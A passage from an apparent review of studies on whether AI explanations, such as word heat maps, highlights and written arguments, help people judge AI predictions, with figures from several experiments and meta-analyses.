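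The experiments by Senoner and colleagues are the strongest evidence that heat maps can improve decisions, because the participants were experts doing realistic work and both groups saw the same AI scores. However, the experiments tested heat maps only against no explanation. A box around the suspicious area might work just as well, so the results show that marking a location helps but don't establish whether graded attribution scores add anything.

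### Why the benefit may not carry over to words

A word heat map also marks locations, but readers can seldom tell from a marked word whether the AI is right. The invented classifier mislabels "The waiter was never rude to us" as negative. Suppose its heat map colours "rude" strongly. A reader who looks only at that word finds what seems to be good evidence for the label. To notice the mistake, the reader must read the whole sentence, which is no quicker with the map than without it.

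Highlights could save more time in a long document if one passage is enough to answer the question. If an AI reports that a contract contains a cancellation clause, a highlight lets the reader check the clause in seconds. The selected quotations that Jain and colleagues tested work similarly. But if the AI reports no such clause, it has nothing to highlight, and the reader would have to search the whole contract to catch a mistake.

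Written explanations can also make checking easier when they contain an argument that the reader can follow. Cohen and colleagues found this with ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. People answered 48.5% correctly when they saw only the AI's prediction and 72.5% when they also saw an explanation by ChatGPT-5. The AI's own accuracy was 60%. With explanations, people answered correctly more often both when the AI was right (89.2% against 62.5%) and when it was wrong (47.5% against 27.5%).

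ChatGPT-5 was prompted to comment briefly on each of the four possible answers, which may have helped people notice when another option was better. Such comments are arguments about the question and don't reveal which words influenced the model. Each group also had only 20 people. When Bansal and colleagues used LSAT questions with about 100 people per group, explanations the researchers adapted from a preparation book brought no significant gain over showing the AI's confidence. The benefit therefore seems to depend on what the explanation contains, not just on its being text.

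In the personnel-selection experiments of *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (2024), heat maps increased reliance on correct advice but not on incorrect advice, and only when people were not under time pressure. They did not improve performance.

### Average effects across studies

The factory workers did better than people working with an AI usually do. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of recent experiments, found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. A format may therefore raise people's accuracy and still leave them less accurate than the AI alone, as Lai and Tan's heat maps did.

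Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People who had an AI's predictions and explanations performed better than people with no help, but only slightly better than people who had the predictions alone. The comparison with predictions alone involved 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger effects, so even this small gain may be an overestimate.

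Haag also compared attributions, counterfactuals and examples, and found no significant difference in their effect on performance. These categories describe the information in an explanation, not how it is presented, so a word heat map and a bar chart of the same scores both count as attributions. The average for attributions could hide a difference between the two formats, which only experiments that hold the AI and its scores constant can measure.
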